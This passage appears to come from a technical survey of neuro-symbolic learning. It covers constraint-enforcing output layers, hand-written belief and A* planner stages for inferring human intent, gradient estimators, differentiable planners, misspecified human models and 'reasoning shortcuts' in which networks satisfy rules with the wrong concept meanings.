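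Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a wall cell, 0.3 to a doorway and 0.2 to a victim's cell, and the rule is that exactly one of these is the intent and it is not the wall. Two outcomes satisfy the rule. "Doorway only" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12, and "victim only" has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07. The penalty is the negative log of their sum, −log 0.19, or about 1.66. If the network changes its output to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.41.

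If the belief stage is also a trained network, training can reduce the penalty by removing the wall from the belief instead of moving the intent away from the wall. If the belief stage is hand-written, training can change only the intent.

The alternative is an output layer that makes violations impossible. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) compute

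p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the network's original probability for output y given input x, c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 0.3, 0.2), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0, 0.6, 0.4).

For a single choice, this just removes the forbidden options. It is harder when the output has many connected parts, such as the steps of a route. Ahmed and colleagues tested both methods on two such tasks: finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and the minimum-weight path across a 12 × 12 terrain map from the game Warcraft II.

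| Task | Method | Valid paths | Exactly correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | Ordinary network | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| 4 × 4 grid | Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 4 grid | Constraint layer | 100% | 37.6% |
| Warcraft map | Ordinary network | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Warcraft map | Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Warcraft map | Constraint layer | 100% | 78.2% |

The penalty helped a lot on one task but little on the other. The layer always produced a valid path, but on the small grid most of those paths were wrong.

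Exact layers like this one become too slow for large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) proposes a faster layer that changes the probabilities just enough for a permitted option to rank first. It turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.395, 0.405, 0.2), so the doorway ranks just above the wall. The rule holds for the top choice but not for the probabilities, since the wall still has almost 40%. In a pipeline, the next stage should therefore receive the choice and not the probabilities. The layer handles connected outputs one at a time, using rules that a program prepares in advance. In the worst case, the computation needed to prepare them grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that constrain a later one.

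Konathala and colleagues got valid paths 100% of the time on 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, compared with 6.4% for an ordinary network. The other exact methods they tried ran out of time. Only 12.1% of the paths were optimal, meaning they had the lowest possible total weight. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, the share of valid paths dropped to 9.4%, because the layer had been enforcing the rule and the network had learned little of it. Adding the layer to a network trained without it worked almost as well as using it throughout, with 11.5% of paths optimal.

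### Valid outputs with swapped meanings

A format rules out impossible values but does not prevent relabelling, because swapped codes are still valid. With 24 places, there are 24! ways to match outputs to places, or about 6 × 10²³, and all of them satisfy the format. For a belief with a yes/no entry for each place, each entry could also use 1 for "closed" instead of "open", which multiplies the number by 2²⁴, to about 10³¹.

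Extra structure reduces the number of possible relabellings but does not make the meaning unique. Suppose the designer also requires the outputs to form six groups of four, one for each category. A relabelling can still reorder the groups and the outputs within each group, which leaves 6! × (4!)⁶ possibilities, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. Similarly, a rule against walking into walls excludes a code that confuses a doorway with a wall, but not one that confuses two doorways.

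A map may have an advantage over a list here. The network of Oguntola and colleagues takes in a grid of beliefs and returns a grid of the same shape, with direct connections between corresponding parts of its earlier and later layers. This design probably makes it easier to learn an output that lines up with the input than a scrambled one, although the network could still learn a scrambled one.

Rules can supplement a small number of labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using only 100 labelled images. On the unlabelled images, they added a penalty, called the semantic loss, for breaking the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. A standard penalty for uncertainty reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from pushing the network towards confident answers. But neither penalty determines which output stands for "3".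 The network learned that from the 100 labels, without which the semantic loss would be the same for all 10! ways of assigning digits to outputs.

### Goals and beliefs that nobody listed

Every format so far requires the designer to know in advance what people might believe or want. Doering and colleagues state this as an assumption of their model, which cannot learn goals or beliefs outside its predefined sets. If a pedestrian is wandering to pass the time, the model still divides all the probability among the 24 places. Its top choice may look like a confident inference, because the softmax has no option for "none of these". The designer could add an "other" option, but training it would require examples of goals that nobody had thought to list.

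The output layers are the main obstacle to a longer list of places. Doering and colleagues note that their network receives routes as coordinates, so it could accept a larger area or longer routes without a redesign. But its output layers have one fixed set of parameters for each place, so a 25th place would need new parameters and more training.

They suggest replacing these layers with a "pointer-style" design that scores whichever candidates are present. One network would turn the person's behaviour into a vector h, another would turn the description of each candidate place j into a vector eⱼ, and the probability of j would be

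p(j) = exp(h · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(h · eₖ).

Each candidate's score, the dot product h · eⱼ, is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Adding a new café would then require only a description, such as its position and what it sells. Random swaps should also be harder to learn, because each score depends on a description rather than an arbitrary number in a list. Doering and colleagues have not built this version. Someone would still have to supply the candidates, and a list of places would leave out intents such as "wait for a friend".

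They also leave to future work the possibility of the model discovering new categories in the data. It might find, for example, that some trips form a cluster of their own, but the cluster would have no name until a person examined the trips and decided what they had in common. Beliefs written in ordinary language don't need a fixed list, but rules like the ones above are harder to enforce without a small set of allowed values.

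## Writing the belief and action stages by hand and training the intent stage between them

Limiting the values an intermediate output can take doesn't prevent its labels from being swapped. Oguntola and colleagues leave less room for swapping by writing two of the three stages by hand. They want to infer intent, so they use a neural network for the intent stage and fixed rules for the belief and action stages. This creates two new problems. The network's output goes into a search algorithm that has no gradient, and the rules have to describe how real people remember a building and move through it.

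### The belief stage

An observation assigns block types, such as wall, door or victim, to cells of the map. The belief stage writes what the player sees into the belief grid with probability 1. After each time step it also moves every probability b closer to a uniform distribution, to represent forgetting:

b → (b + ε) / (1 + Kε).

K is the number of block types, and Oguntola and colleagues set ε to 0.01. With four types, a probability of 1 becomes 1.01/1.04 = 0.971 after one step. The other three probabilities each go from 0 to 0.01/1.04 = 0.0096, so the total is still 1.

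This forgetting compounds, because each step divides the gap between b and 1/K by 1 + Kε. With four block types, the gap halves about every 18 steps. The pipeline makes a prediction roughly every half second. If the belief fades by one step per prediction, a cell where the player last saw a wall a minute ago has a probability of 0.257 of being a wall, compared with 0.25 for a cell she has never seen. More block types would make the belief fade faster. "Wall" remains slightly more probable than the other types, so a planner that uses the most probable type would still go around the wall, but a planner that weighs the probabilities would hardly distinguish the wall from unexplored space. Oguntola and colleagues do not specify which kind of planner they use.

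The belief also starts out uniform, although the players had received the building's original layout before the mission. If a player expects a clear way through the kitchen because the floor plan shows one, the pipeline still starts with "unknown" for the kitchen, so it does not represent her mistaken belief about the rubble. A designer can find this problem by reading one line of the algorithm, which a learned belief stage would not have, and can fix it by using the floor plan as the starting belief. Training can't change what the grid means, because the rule has no parameters. The rule also doesn't block any gradient that the intent stage needs, because it comes before that stage.

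### The action stage

The action stage is A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* extends partial routes one step at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it chooses is a shortest one. The stage takes the belief grid and a target location, and returns one action: turn left, turn right, operate a door, operate a lever, treat a victim, or none. The list doesn't include moving forward, which "none" presumably covers.

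A fixed planner gives its input a meaning because it always uses that input in the same way. Suppose the storeroom is on the player's left and the office is on her right, and the intent stage has swapped the two. A learned action stage could undo the swap, but A* would plan a route to the storeroom and predict a left turn when the recording shows the player turning right towards the office. A* also can't ignore the intent, because it has no other source for the destination, and this rules out collapse. The counting module with no parameters made its neighbours more faithful in a similar way.

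This protection is incomplete, since any target in roughly the right direction produces the correct turn. It also depends on the assumption that someone who intends to reach a place takes a shortest route to it through the building as she believes it to be. A player who looks over her shoulder, hesitates or takes a familiar detour violates that assumption.

### Making labels with the planner

Oguntola and colleagues could train the intent stage directly if they had either a gradient through A* or a label for each intent. They have neither. Their solution is an inverse action model, a second network h that takes a belief and an action and returns a probability for each intent. By Bayes' rule, its target is

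p(z | b, a) ∝ p(a | b, z) × p(z | b).

The first factor comes from A* and is 1 if A* would take action a to reach z, and 0 otherwise. The second is a prior, which the designers also write by hand. It is proportional to 1/distance in cells where the belief contains a victim or a door, and 0 elsewhere. Distance is the L1 distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between the player and the cell.

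Suppose there are three candidates and the player turns right:

| Candidate | Distance | First action from A* | Prior | Probability after "turn right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near victim | 2 | Right | 0.571 | 0.8 |
| Door | 4 | Left | 0.286 | 0 |
| Far victim | 8 | Right | 0.143 | 0.2 |

The priors are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each divided by their sum, 0.875. Turning right rules out the door, and dividing the remaining two priors by their sum, 0.714, makes them add up to 1.

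The first of two training phases produces the network h. For each belief state from the recordings, a program draws several intents from the prior and runs A* to get an action for each. From the resulting belief-action-intent triples, h learns to predict the intent given the belief and the action. Of 1,000 draws in the example, about 714 would lead to a right turn, and about 571 of those would have the near victim as their intent, so h learns to give that intent a probability of about 80% when the action is a right turn. This phase doesn't use the players' own actions.

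In the second phase, h takes the belief and the player's actual action at each moment in a recording, and the program draws an intent from h's output. The intent stage g learns to predict this intent from the belief alone, so it can forecast where a player is going before she moves. A* runs only while the program is making triples, and no gradient has to pass through it. The labels are map positions, so g learns to output map positions rather than a code that people can't read.

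The inverse action model leaves a lot to the prior. Suppose players in this belief state turn right 90% of the time. With no other source of labels, g would learn

0.9 × (0.8, 0, 0.2) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.72, 0.10, 0.18).

The recordings lowered the door's probability from 0.286 to 0.10. But the near victim is still four times as likely as the far one, and that ratio comes entirely from the assumption about distance. If players turned right exactly 71.4% of the time, g would reproduce the prior.

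L1 distance is a crude basis for such an influential number because it ignores walls. A victim two cells away, behind a wall, may take twenty steps to reach. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from written descriptions of what they do, uses the same kind of prior but divides by the length of the shortest plan for reaching each goal. This accounts for walls but requires running the planner for every candidate goal.

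When a recording shows which place the player reached next, Oguntola and colleagues combine this realised goal with the output of h to form the label, so the supervision is partly direct. If the player goes on to treat the far victim, the label can favour that victim despite its low prior. In a complete recording, every moment before the last such visit has a realised goal, so h may matter little for most of a mission. They report no comparison with a version trained on realised goals alone. Their accuracy figures, such as 73.0% for the basic version, use the next place reached as the correct answer, so they don't show how much the inverse action model contributes.

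### Summing over the intents

It is a common misconception that a hand-written stage must be differentiable before a network can learn beside it, according to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). The simplest alternative is the method already described for short lists, which runs the action stage once for every intent. A mission has 34 victims plus the doors and openings, so a program can run A* to each one. The pipeline's probability for the recorded action is then the total probability of the intents that lead to it. If g currently outputs the prior from the example,

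p(right | b) = 0.571 + 0.143 = 0.714.

Training adjusts g to raise the logarithm of this number, which is differentiable in g. If g produces its probabilities with a softmax, the gradient for each score is the probability after seeing the action minus the current probability:

(0.8, 0, 0.2) − (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) = (0.229, −0.286, 0.057).

So this method pushes g towards the same kind of target that h provides, except that g's current output replaces the hand-written prior, and evidence from other situations can gradually override that output. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) turns this connection into a general training method. The program repeatedly calculates the probability of each intermediate value given the correct final answer, then trains the network to predict those probabilities. They show that this recovers the usual end-to-end gradient when the calculation is exact.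 The method also works with approximate calculations, and the hand-written stage does not need to be differentiable.

Without the hand-written prior, training can reinforce an arbitrary preference in g. In the example, the right turn fits both victims equally well, but the gradient raises the near victim's score four times as much as the far victim's because g already favoured the near victim. If g started with random weights, the victim it favoured would be random until the network was trained on similar situations where the two victims required different turns.

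Niculae and colleagues report that summing over every option tends to work better than approximations when there is enough computing power to do it. They recommend writing an exact version for testing even when the real problem is too large to solve that way. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses sparsemax and only tries options with a probability above zero. In one experiment, a player picked one of 16 images and sent one of 256 code words to a second player, who had to identify the image. Summing over all 256 words gave a success rate of 93.37%. The sparsemax version reached 93.35% with an average of about three runs instead of 256, while the best method based on random sampling reached 55.36%.

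Summing over possible intents works when each intent is a single place on a map, but not when it is a sequence of places, because there are too many sequences. For example, there are about 33 million ways to choose the next five of 34 victims in order.

### Sampling and perturbing

With too many intents to try, a program can sample one from g, run the planner once, and make that intent less likely in proportion to the resulting error. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It uses the identity

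∂E[F(z)] = E[F(z) × ∂log g(z | b)],

where F(z) is the error after choosing intent z, E is the average over intents drawn from g, and ∂ is the derivative with respect to g's parameters. The planner only has to return an answer, so it can be any program. As Niculae and colleagues explain, the estimate is correct on average, but it can be so noisy that training fails.

In the example, let the error be 0 if A* turns right and 1 if it turns left. The gradient is noisy because 71% of samples have no error and change nothing, while the other 29% cause a large change. Subtracting the average error, 0.286, from each sample's error keeps the gradient the same on average and halves the variance for the near victim's score, because correct guesses now contribute too. Niculae and colleagues advise against ever using the estimator without such a correction.

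Other methods suit planners that take continuous numbers, such as the cost of crossing each cell. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) introduced the Warcraft path-finding task, in which a network converts an image of the terrain into costs and an unmodified solver finds the cheapest path. The paper's method substitutes for the missing gradient by running the solver again with altered costs and comparing the two paths.

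*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) instead adds random noise to the costs and averages the solver's answers. Suppose a player can reach the office in 6 steps through a burning kitchen or in 9 steps along a corridor, and the network estimates that the fire counts as 2 extra steps. The kitchen route counts as 8 steps, so the solver always chooses it, and a slightly higher estimate makes no difference. If we add noise from a standard normal distribution to the estimate, the solver chooses the kitchen 84% of the time. Raising the estimate to 2.1 lowers this to 82%. Because small changes in the estimate now change the average answer, the network can be trained by gradient descent. In the Warcraft experiment, the network received 10,000 maps with their shortest paths but never the true costs. After a few passes through the data, it predicted paths accurately on new maps.

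These methods would suit a pipeline that had to learn how strongly players avoid fire. They are less suited to learning a single destination, because a slight change to its coordinates can put it inside a wall, while a small change in a cost has a clear interpretation. They can recover only relative costs, since doubling every cost leaves the lowest-cost path the same.

### Planners that can learn

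A designer can also replace A* with a planner that has a gradient. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built one from value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every position s:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

R is the reward, P gives the probability of reaching position s′ after action a, and γ is a discount factor. On a grid, each move leads only to a neighbouring cell, so the sum is a convolution, the operation image-recognition networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. The maximum is another standard layer. Repeating the two layers spreads value outward from the goal. If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a cell one step away gets 0.9 and a cell two steps away gets 0.81. A cell twenty steps away gets nothing until the layers have been repeated enough times for value to reach it.

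Every operation has a gradient except at isolated points, so the network can learn the reward map and the effects of moves from demonstrated actions. Tamar and colleagues found that it coped better with new maps than networks without a planning module. But they emphasise that the learned rewards and effects of moves need not match the true ones, because the network is trained only to produce good actions. A peak in the reward map therefore may not mark the player's goal.

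Learning the rules of movement is also unreliable. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that value iteration networks don't fully learn to forbid impossible moves, and often get trapped and stop moving. A hand-written A* excludes such moves from the start. Long routes are also difficult because they need more iterations, and training has to calculate gradients back through all of them (*Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, 2022). In *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues added shortcuts between layers, which let them train networks with hundreds of layers.

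*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) made the belief stage learnable as well. The robot has a map but doesn't know its position on it. A filter updates a probability for each position after every move and sensor reading. A planner then calculates the value of each action at each position and averages each action's values across positions, weighted by the probabilities. This planning method, called QMDP, is fast but approximate. Karkus and colleagues trained the whole network on demonstrated actions, with no labels for the robot's true position or belief.

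The table shows how often the robot completed each task. The first column gives results for the same planning method with the true, hand-written model of the robot and its surroundings.

| Task | True model | QMDP-Net | Filter replaced by a general memory network | General network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 grid | 97.6% | 98.6% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
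| Hallway2, a standard test | 37.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

The structure helped a great deal on the first two tasks, but the learned model also beat the true one, by a wide margin in the maze. Karkus and colleagues explain that the network can learn an "incorrect" model that compensates for the weaknesses of the approximate planner. For example, the filter and the planner each contain a description of how the robot moves, and forcing them to share one sometimes made performance worse, so the two stages can work best with different descriptions.

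Performance improved partly because the model was allowed to drift away from the truth. This helps a robot get through a maze, but it makes the robot's belief a less reliable thing to read. A learnable planner therefore fits best when the rules of movement are unknown and the actions matter more than the explanation. If people are going to read the intermediate outputs, a fixed planner is safer, provided it describes the people being modeled well enough.

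### When the rules are wrong about people

In the 2021 pipeline only the intent stage learns to match the players, so errors in the hand-written rules around it distort what it learns. The belief stage, for instance, treats everything in the player's view as noticed, but Tong and Bode (2022), in *The principles of pedestrian route choice*, conclude from a review of earlier research that pedestrians take in information selectively. Suppose a player runs past a nearby victim without noticing, then turns the other way. The belief grid now contains the victim with probability 1, and h correctly infers that the player isn't heading for the victim. If this happens often, g will learn that players tend to pass over nearby victims. A teammate who relied on g would then assume that the player had decided against helping, when he should be pointing the victim out.

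*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error, in which an observer is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shopper can't properly judge the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't realise this learns that she values flashy packaging. At worst, the robot treats the person's choice as the worst one possible and updates strongly towards the opposite of her real preference. Some of these errors do much less damage than others, so a designer who can't avoid them may be able to choose the safer kind.

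The action stage has a similar problem, because people often don't take the shortest path, as A* does. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, analysed a very large set of GPS traces from two US cities. Walkers strayed further from the shortest path on longer trips. They also tended to choose different routes when the start and destination were swapped, which random errors around a shortest path would not explain. A model in which people prefer streets that point towards their destination predicted the routes better than one based on distance plus noise. According to MIT's *How the brain navigates cities*, the routes are still close to the shortest. This suggests that A* is a fair approximation with consistent errors, although walking through a city may differ from searching a damaged building.

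A small departure from the shortest route can cause a large error, because A* gives every action except the one it chooses a probability of zero. Suppose the player in the earlier example is heading for the door on the left, but turns right because that way seems more direct. The inverse action model then gives her true goal a probability of 0. If we assume that people follow the planner only 90% of the time, the probabilities after the right turn are 0.77 for the near victim, 0.04 for the door and 0.19 for the far victim. If her next two actions fit only the door, its probability rises to 0.78. *NIPE* combines evidence in this way, using a planner that makes worse actions less likely but not impossible. The inverse action model of Oguntola and colleagues takes only one action at a time, so after a misleading turn, only a realised goal can correct the label.

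*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies more generally how much an error in the model of a person distorts the inferred reward. It proves that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward. The proof uses a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions that the observer records, which Hong et al. consider unlikely in practice.

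Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π*, π̃)].

The left side is the expected squared difference between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. The right side contains the average gap between the person's behaviour π* and the model π̃, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is positive if behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but Hong and colleagues found that it held for many natural biases. In their tests with simulated biases and with human players, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

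The bound is uninformative for plain A*, because the KL divergence is infinite if people ever take an action that the model gives zero probability. Allowing for occasional departures from the planner makes the divergence finite. This is another reason to soften the planner, although the bound does not directly cover the 2021 pipeline, which infers destinations rather than reward parameters.

Adding noise is not enough if people depart systematically from the planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes a noisy but otherwise rational person. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead, so she goes to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. An observer who assumes she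 looks further ahead infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

The alternative is to write a more realistic planner. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. Its planner is a version of A* that has a random limit on how many positions it examines and picks each one at random, with a preference for promising ones. This lets an observer recognise a goal even when the person backtracks or fails. In one of the paper's games, a player has to collect keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. A player who wastes her only key on the first door can no longer reach the gem behind the second, but the model still infers that she wanted it.

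Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of eight people who watched the same ten games. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a standard method that assumes players plan well and slip at random. They also tested their model on games played by five people, whose way of planning was unknown. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building game, which had five. When simulated players gave up planning much sooner than the model assumed, its accuracy in the gem game fell from 73% to 53%, so a more realistic planner can still be wrong about a particular person.

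A planner like this could replace A* in the 2021 pipeline without a new training method. The first phase only needs a program that returns an action for each belief and intent, and the program can be random. If it sometimes turns right on the way to the door, some of the right turns in the training triples will have the door as their intent, and h will learn not to rule out the door when the action is a right turn.

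## When the rules are satisfied by the wrong meanings

A network can match every recorded action and still output the wrong intents, because even a planner that describes people perfectly rules out only the intents that lead to the wrong action. This is the main objection to relying on hand-written stages to give intermediate outputs their meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this problem "reasoning shortcuts" and analyse it in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

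In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network extracts concepts from an input and a fixed rule derives the answer from those concepts. A concept is a named property, such as "red light". The training data contain inputs and answers but usually no concepts. A pipeline with A* as its action stage has the same layout, with the intent as the concept and the action as the answer.

They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as the network possibly can, but does not match the true concepts. Because a shortcut already has the lowest possible error, better training would not correct it, and nobody can detect it from the answers alone.

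### Pedestrians read as red lights

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network outputs "red light" in both cases. The car still stops whenever it should, even if the data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. Engineers then reuse the same concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then fails to stop for a pedestrian because the network labels the pedestrian as a red light.

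The error also makes the car's explanations wrong, because the car would cite a red light after stopping for a pedestrian. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the error undermines formal verification too. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof gives little assurance of safety if the concept is never active when a pedestrian is present.

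If the system applies the rule when it makes a prediction, its answer always agrees with the rule and the stated concepts. Shortcuts don't weaken this guarantee or lower accuracy on data like the training data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* concludes that they do no harm when accurate and rule-abiding answers are the only goal. A rule that acts only as a penalty during training, like the semantic loss, doesn't guarantee that answers will follow it afterwards.

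But the guarantee applies only to the stated concepts, not to the world. The ambulance obeys its rule about red lights even as it drives at the pedestrian. Likewise, A* guarantees that the predicted action begins a shortest route to the stated target, through the building as the belief stage represents it. It does not guarantee that the player is going there.

### Counting the wrong meanings

Marconato and colleagues derive a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let β be the rule and let α be a map from each true concept c to the concept that the network reports. The map fits the data if the reported concept always gives the same answer as the true one. The number of maps that fit is

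N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the data],

where A is the set of maps the network can learn, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correct map, α(c) = c, always fits, so there are N − 1 shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine a single answer.

To apply it to intents, imagine a corridor with three goals, L, R1 and R2, from left to right. Position A is between L and R1, and position B is between R1 and R2. The table shows which reported goals would give the correct first action.

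| True goal | First action from A | Reports that fit at A | First action from B | Reports that fit at B | Reports that fit at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Left | L | Left | L or R1 | L |
| R1 | Right | R1 or R2 | Left | L or R1 | R1 |
| R2 | Right | R1 or R2 | Right | R2 | R2 |

If every recording starts at A, 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps fit. Three of them are wrong: one swaps R1 and R2, one maps both to R1, and one maps both to R2. More recordings from A would not rule out the wrong maps, but adding recordings from B would.

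This works only if the intent stage treats each goal the same way at every position. The stage receives the player's belief, which includes her position, so a flexible network could use one map at A and another at B. Four maps fit at each position, so 4 × 4 = 16 combinations fit, and 15 of them are wrong.

Requiring an intent to persist through a journey would remove some of these combinations. A player walking from A to R2 passes B, where only "R2" fits, so the network would have to report R2 at A as well. Similarly, a player walking from B to L fixes the report for L at both positions. But a player heading for R1 never goes past it, so the network could still report R1 as R2 from A and as L from B, which leaves four combinations.

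*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a similar example with two bits, where the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads the pair as a whole can learn any of 16 maps that always give the correct answer. If it has to read both bits the same way, only two maps remain, the correct one and one that flips every bit. Shared reading can't remove a symmetry in the task's rule, and here flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

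The number of maps that fit grows quickly. If the data include every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map, each answer that follows from M combinations multiplies this number by M^M. From position A, this gives 1¹ × 2² = 4. Marconato and colleagues also apply the formula to BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes/no concepts. In BDD-OIA, 280 combinations of the relevant concepts lead to "stop" and 7 lead to "move forward", so 280²⁸⁰ × 7⁷ maps fit, or about 10⁶⁹¹.

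The formula leaves out networks that divide the probability between several concepts. From A, a network could give R1 and R2 a probability of 0.5 each whenever the player is heading right. If the system sums over the intents that lead to the recorded action, any mixture of fitting maps also fits, so two fitting maps give infinitely many fitting mixtures. If only the correct map fits, no mixture can match it. This requires that mixing two concepts with different answers always makes the system less certain of its answer, which is true when it sums over intents.

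These results do not fully cover softened planners, which suit human behaviour better, because in those planners an intent can lead to more than one action. For example, a player wandering without a destination might turn left half the time. A network could assign equal probability to her heading for L and for R1, and predict her turns as well as if it had recognised that she was wandering, although neither goal alone would fit her turns.

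### Four causes and their remedies

Each cause of shortcuts corresponds to a part of the theorem. The rule β may give the same answer for different concepts, and the data may cover too few cases to distinguish them. The training objective checks only the final answer. The architecture determines A, the set of maps that the network can learn. Marconato and colleagues match each cause with a remedy, and the corridor shows how much each remedy can achieve.

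| Cause | Remedy | What it requires | Fitting maps in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Train on several tasks that use the same concepts | Correct answers for the extra tasks | From A, also predicting how long she will walk: 4 → 1 |
| Data coverage | Label some of the concepts | A record of the true concepts | From A, labelling R1: 4 → 2; labelling R1 and R2: 4 → 1 |
| Objective | Reconstruction: make the network rebuild the input from the concepts | A second network, which is hard to train on complex inputs | From A: 4 → 2 |
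| Architecture | Disentanglement: make each reported concept depend only on the matching true one | Concepts that the network can read separately | From A and B, reading goals the same way at both: 16 → 1 |

Reconstruction works by forcing different concepts to have different codes. If the first network output R1 for both R1 and R2, the second network could not recover which goal the player had. However, it could still rebuild the input if the two names were swapped, so reconstruction alone does not prevent relabelling. Adding a single label for R1 rules out the swap and leaves only the correct map.

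Disentanglement is easiest when the concepts are separate objects of the same kind. For example, a designer can read two handwritten digits by running the same network on each image. The concepts in a driving scene are harder to separate because they all come from one picture.

### How well the remedies worked

Marconato and colleagues tested three methods: DeepProbLog, which sums the probabilities of all the concepts that lead to the right answer; the semantic loss; and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. Most of the tasks used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave the networks only the result of a calculation on the digits.

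The first test used sums of two digits and included all 100 possible pairs, so gaps in the data could not cause shortcuts. The researchers trained networks with each method until 30 gave nearly perfect answers. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. Disentanglement reduced this to 0% for all three, because if a network reads both images the same way and two identical digits sum to 8, it has to read each one as a 4.

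Disentanglement was not enough when the data had gaps. In a harder version, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network could then read every digit as the one five higher or lower and still get every sum right. For example, it could read 0 + 6 as 5 + 1. All the networks in this test used disentanglement, and some had further remedies, such as an entropy term, which pushes a network to use all ten digits equally often. The table shows the F1 score for the digits, out of 100.

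| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores with labels alone are surprising because, once a network reads 4 and 9 correctly, the sums determine every other digit, so in theory no shortcut remains. But the theorem counts only perfect solutions, and training does not always find one. The researchers also tuned the methods for accurate sums, as is usual in the field, without considering the accuracy of the digits. So even when a remedy removes every shortcut in theory, researchers still need to test the concepts directly.

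Training on several tasks worked better. In another test, the networks saw only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Those trained on sums alone scored about 0 at recognising the digits, because reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gives the same sums. Those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78. They never learned to recognise a 2, because it appeared only in 0 × 2, where reading it as any digit gives the same product. Networks trained on both tasks scored between 98 and 100.

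On the real driving images, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, because it was the only one of the three that guaranteed compliance with the traffic rules. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Adding labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels did not fix the concepts for turning left, because they were often wrong. The entropy term alone raised the concept score only to 48.1. Remedies that need no new information therefore helped much less here than disentanglement had with the digits, and the researchers conclude that no general recipe exists.

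### Checking for shortcuts before training

A program can search hand-written rules for shortcuts before anyone trains the network, which is a clear advantage over a learned stage. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this search as a constraint-satisfaction problem, like a sudoku that should have only one solution. Their program takes the rules and the intended meaning of each output, then looks for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules.

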